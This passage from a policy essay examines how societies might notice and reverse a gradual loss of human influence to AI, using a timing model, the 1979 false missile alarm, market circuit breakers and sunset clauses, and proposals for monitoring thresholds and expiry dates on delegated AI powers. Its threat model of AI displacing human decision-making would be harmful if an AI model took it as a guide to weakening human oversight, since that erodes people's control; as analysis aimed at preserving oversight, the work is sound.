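| 3 months | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| 6 months | 8.7 | 3.7 |
| 12 months | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Saving time before agreement is therefore more useful than saving time during the reversal. If each year of delay adds six months to the reversal, agreeing a year sooner brings the finish forward by eighteen months, while a reversal method that is a year faster brings it forward by twelve. Even this may be too optimistic, because the reversal could suddenly become several times longer when the last people who know how to do the work retire.

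In the model, a slower process is safer only if it delays the point of no return by more than it delays recognition. If the case that failed runs at half speed, without the rising difficulty of reversal, *N* is 38 years. If people recognise the danger once the harm reaches a certain size, *R* doubles from 12 to 24. Agreement and reversal still take 5 and 6 years, so people finish in year 35 and succeed. But slower change may be harder to notice. If *R* triples to 36, they finish in year 47 and miss the deadline by nine years instead of four.

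For a false missile alarm, the same sum is measured in minutes. In November 1979, officers needed about six minutes to judge that the apparent attack wasn't real. Suppose it took two more to tell everyone who could order a launch. *V* is zero as long as nobody has fired, because leaders need only hold back, and infinite after a launch. If a president had to launch by minute 20 to save the missiles in their silos, eight minutes would be soon enough. If the screens showed submarine missiles that could land in seven minutes, and the president would launch before they landed, eight minutes would be too late.

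### Creating an event where there is none

A slow harm lacks a single event that prompts people to act, but people could create one. They could agree in advance on a threshold for action, regularly measure how much influence people still have, and set an expiry date for every power they delegate to AI.

Stock markets already use a threshold to trigger a pause. Under rules that took effect in 2013, American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day before late afternoon. This happened automatically four times in March 2020. Everyone accepts the index, though, and a short pause does little harm before trading resumes. A threshold for AI would be harder to use, because there is no accepted index of human influence, and a ministry that stopped using AI might have to stop paying pensions.

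Narayanan and Kapoor announced in 2025 that they would develop their public ranking of AI agents into an early-warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They caution that reaching that threshold may not be enough to change anything in practice. Their system could therefore warn a government that AI can do a tax inspector's job, but it could not detect that inspectors have stopped making the decisions.

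Kasirzadeh proposes separate bodies that would monitor particular sectors and share their data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole system. She considers the objection that nobody could track so many small harms, and replies that their complexity is why monitoring is necessary. This is a better argument that such bodies are needed than that they could do the job. She leaves where to set the thresholds to later work, and Kulveit and colleagues list it as an open research problem. A government would have to start with partly arbitrary thresholds, which might be so low that people learned to ignore them, or too high to help.

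A rough line could still be useful. If regular measurement led people to recognise the danger in year 6 instead of year 12, it would turn the failed case into the successful one. If they also agreed on a response beforehand, and this cut *A* from 5 years to 1, they would finish the reversal in year 13, or in the last quarter of year 14 if each year of delay added three months to it. But prior agreement can't make up for late recognition. Even with it, people who recognised the danger in year 12 would finish in year 19, exactly at the point of no return.

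The measurements would have to cover who makes decisions as well as how widely people use AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest recording how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much AI takes part in lobbying and financial regulation. They admit that researchers don't yet know how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence. A ministry could keep a high score for human decision-making by having officials sign decisions they had not read. Independent auditors could check for this by giving officials some deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many they reject.

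Expiry dates require less measurement, because they take effect on a set day. A law might let an agency use AI to decide benefit claims for three years, after which the permission would lapse unless parliament renewed it. Expiry dates on other powers have had mixed results. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers and set several to expire at the end of 2005. It later made most of them permanent and repeatedly extended others until they lapsed in 2020. The dates forced Congress to debate the powers but seldom led it to withdraw them.

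An expiry date can be dangerous when it applies to limits, as with New START, but it is a safeguard when it applies to the power given to AI. However, parliament can refuse to renew that power only if the agency can still do the work without AI. Otherwise, refusing would mean closing the service.

Legislatures would have to set the thresholds and expiry dates, which would mean slowing down a popular service to prevent a harm that voters can't see. Statistical offices would need data that companies regard as commercial secrets. Ministries and firms would have to pay staff to practise work that AI does more cheaply, and that expense is easy to cut when money is short. Other countries would have to hold back too. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some do, the most powerful economies could end up in the countries whose people have the least influence, so they expect limits on AI to serve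 mostly as stopgaps.

The American government has been slow to act even where the two camps agree. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their later essay that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers. They suspect that resilience has little appeal because it requires many agencies, legislators and local bodies to work together, and each can block the others. A president can restrict a few AI companies by order, and the companies bear most of the cost, so a dramatic measure against a sudden danger is easier to adopt than years of dull work against a gradual one.

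A parliament could begin with its own staff, since it would need no rival's consent. It could rule that any task it hands to AI goes back to people after two years unless members vote otherwise. It could also require staff to do the task without AI for a week before each vote. If the staff could no longer do it, members would find out while some of the people who used to do the work were still there to teach them.
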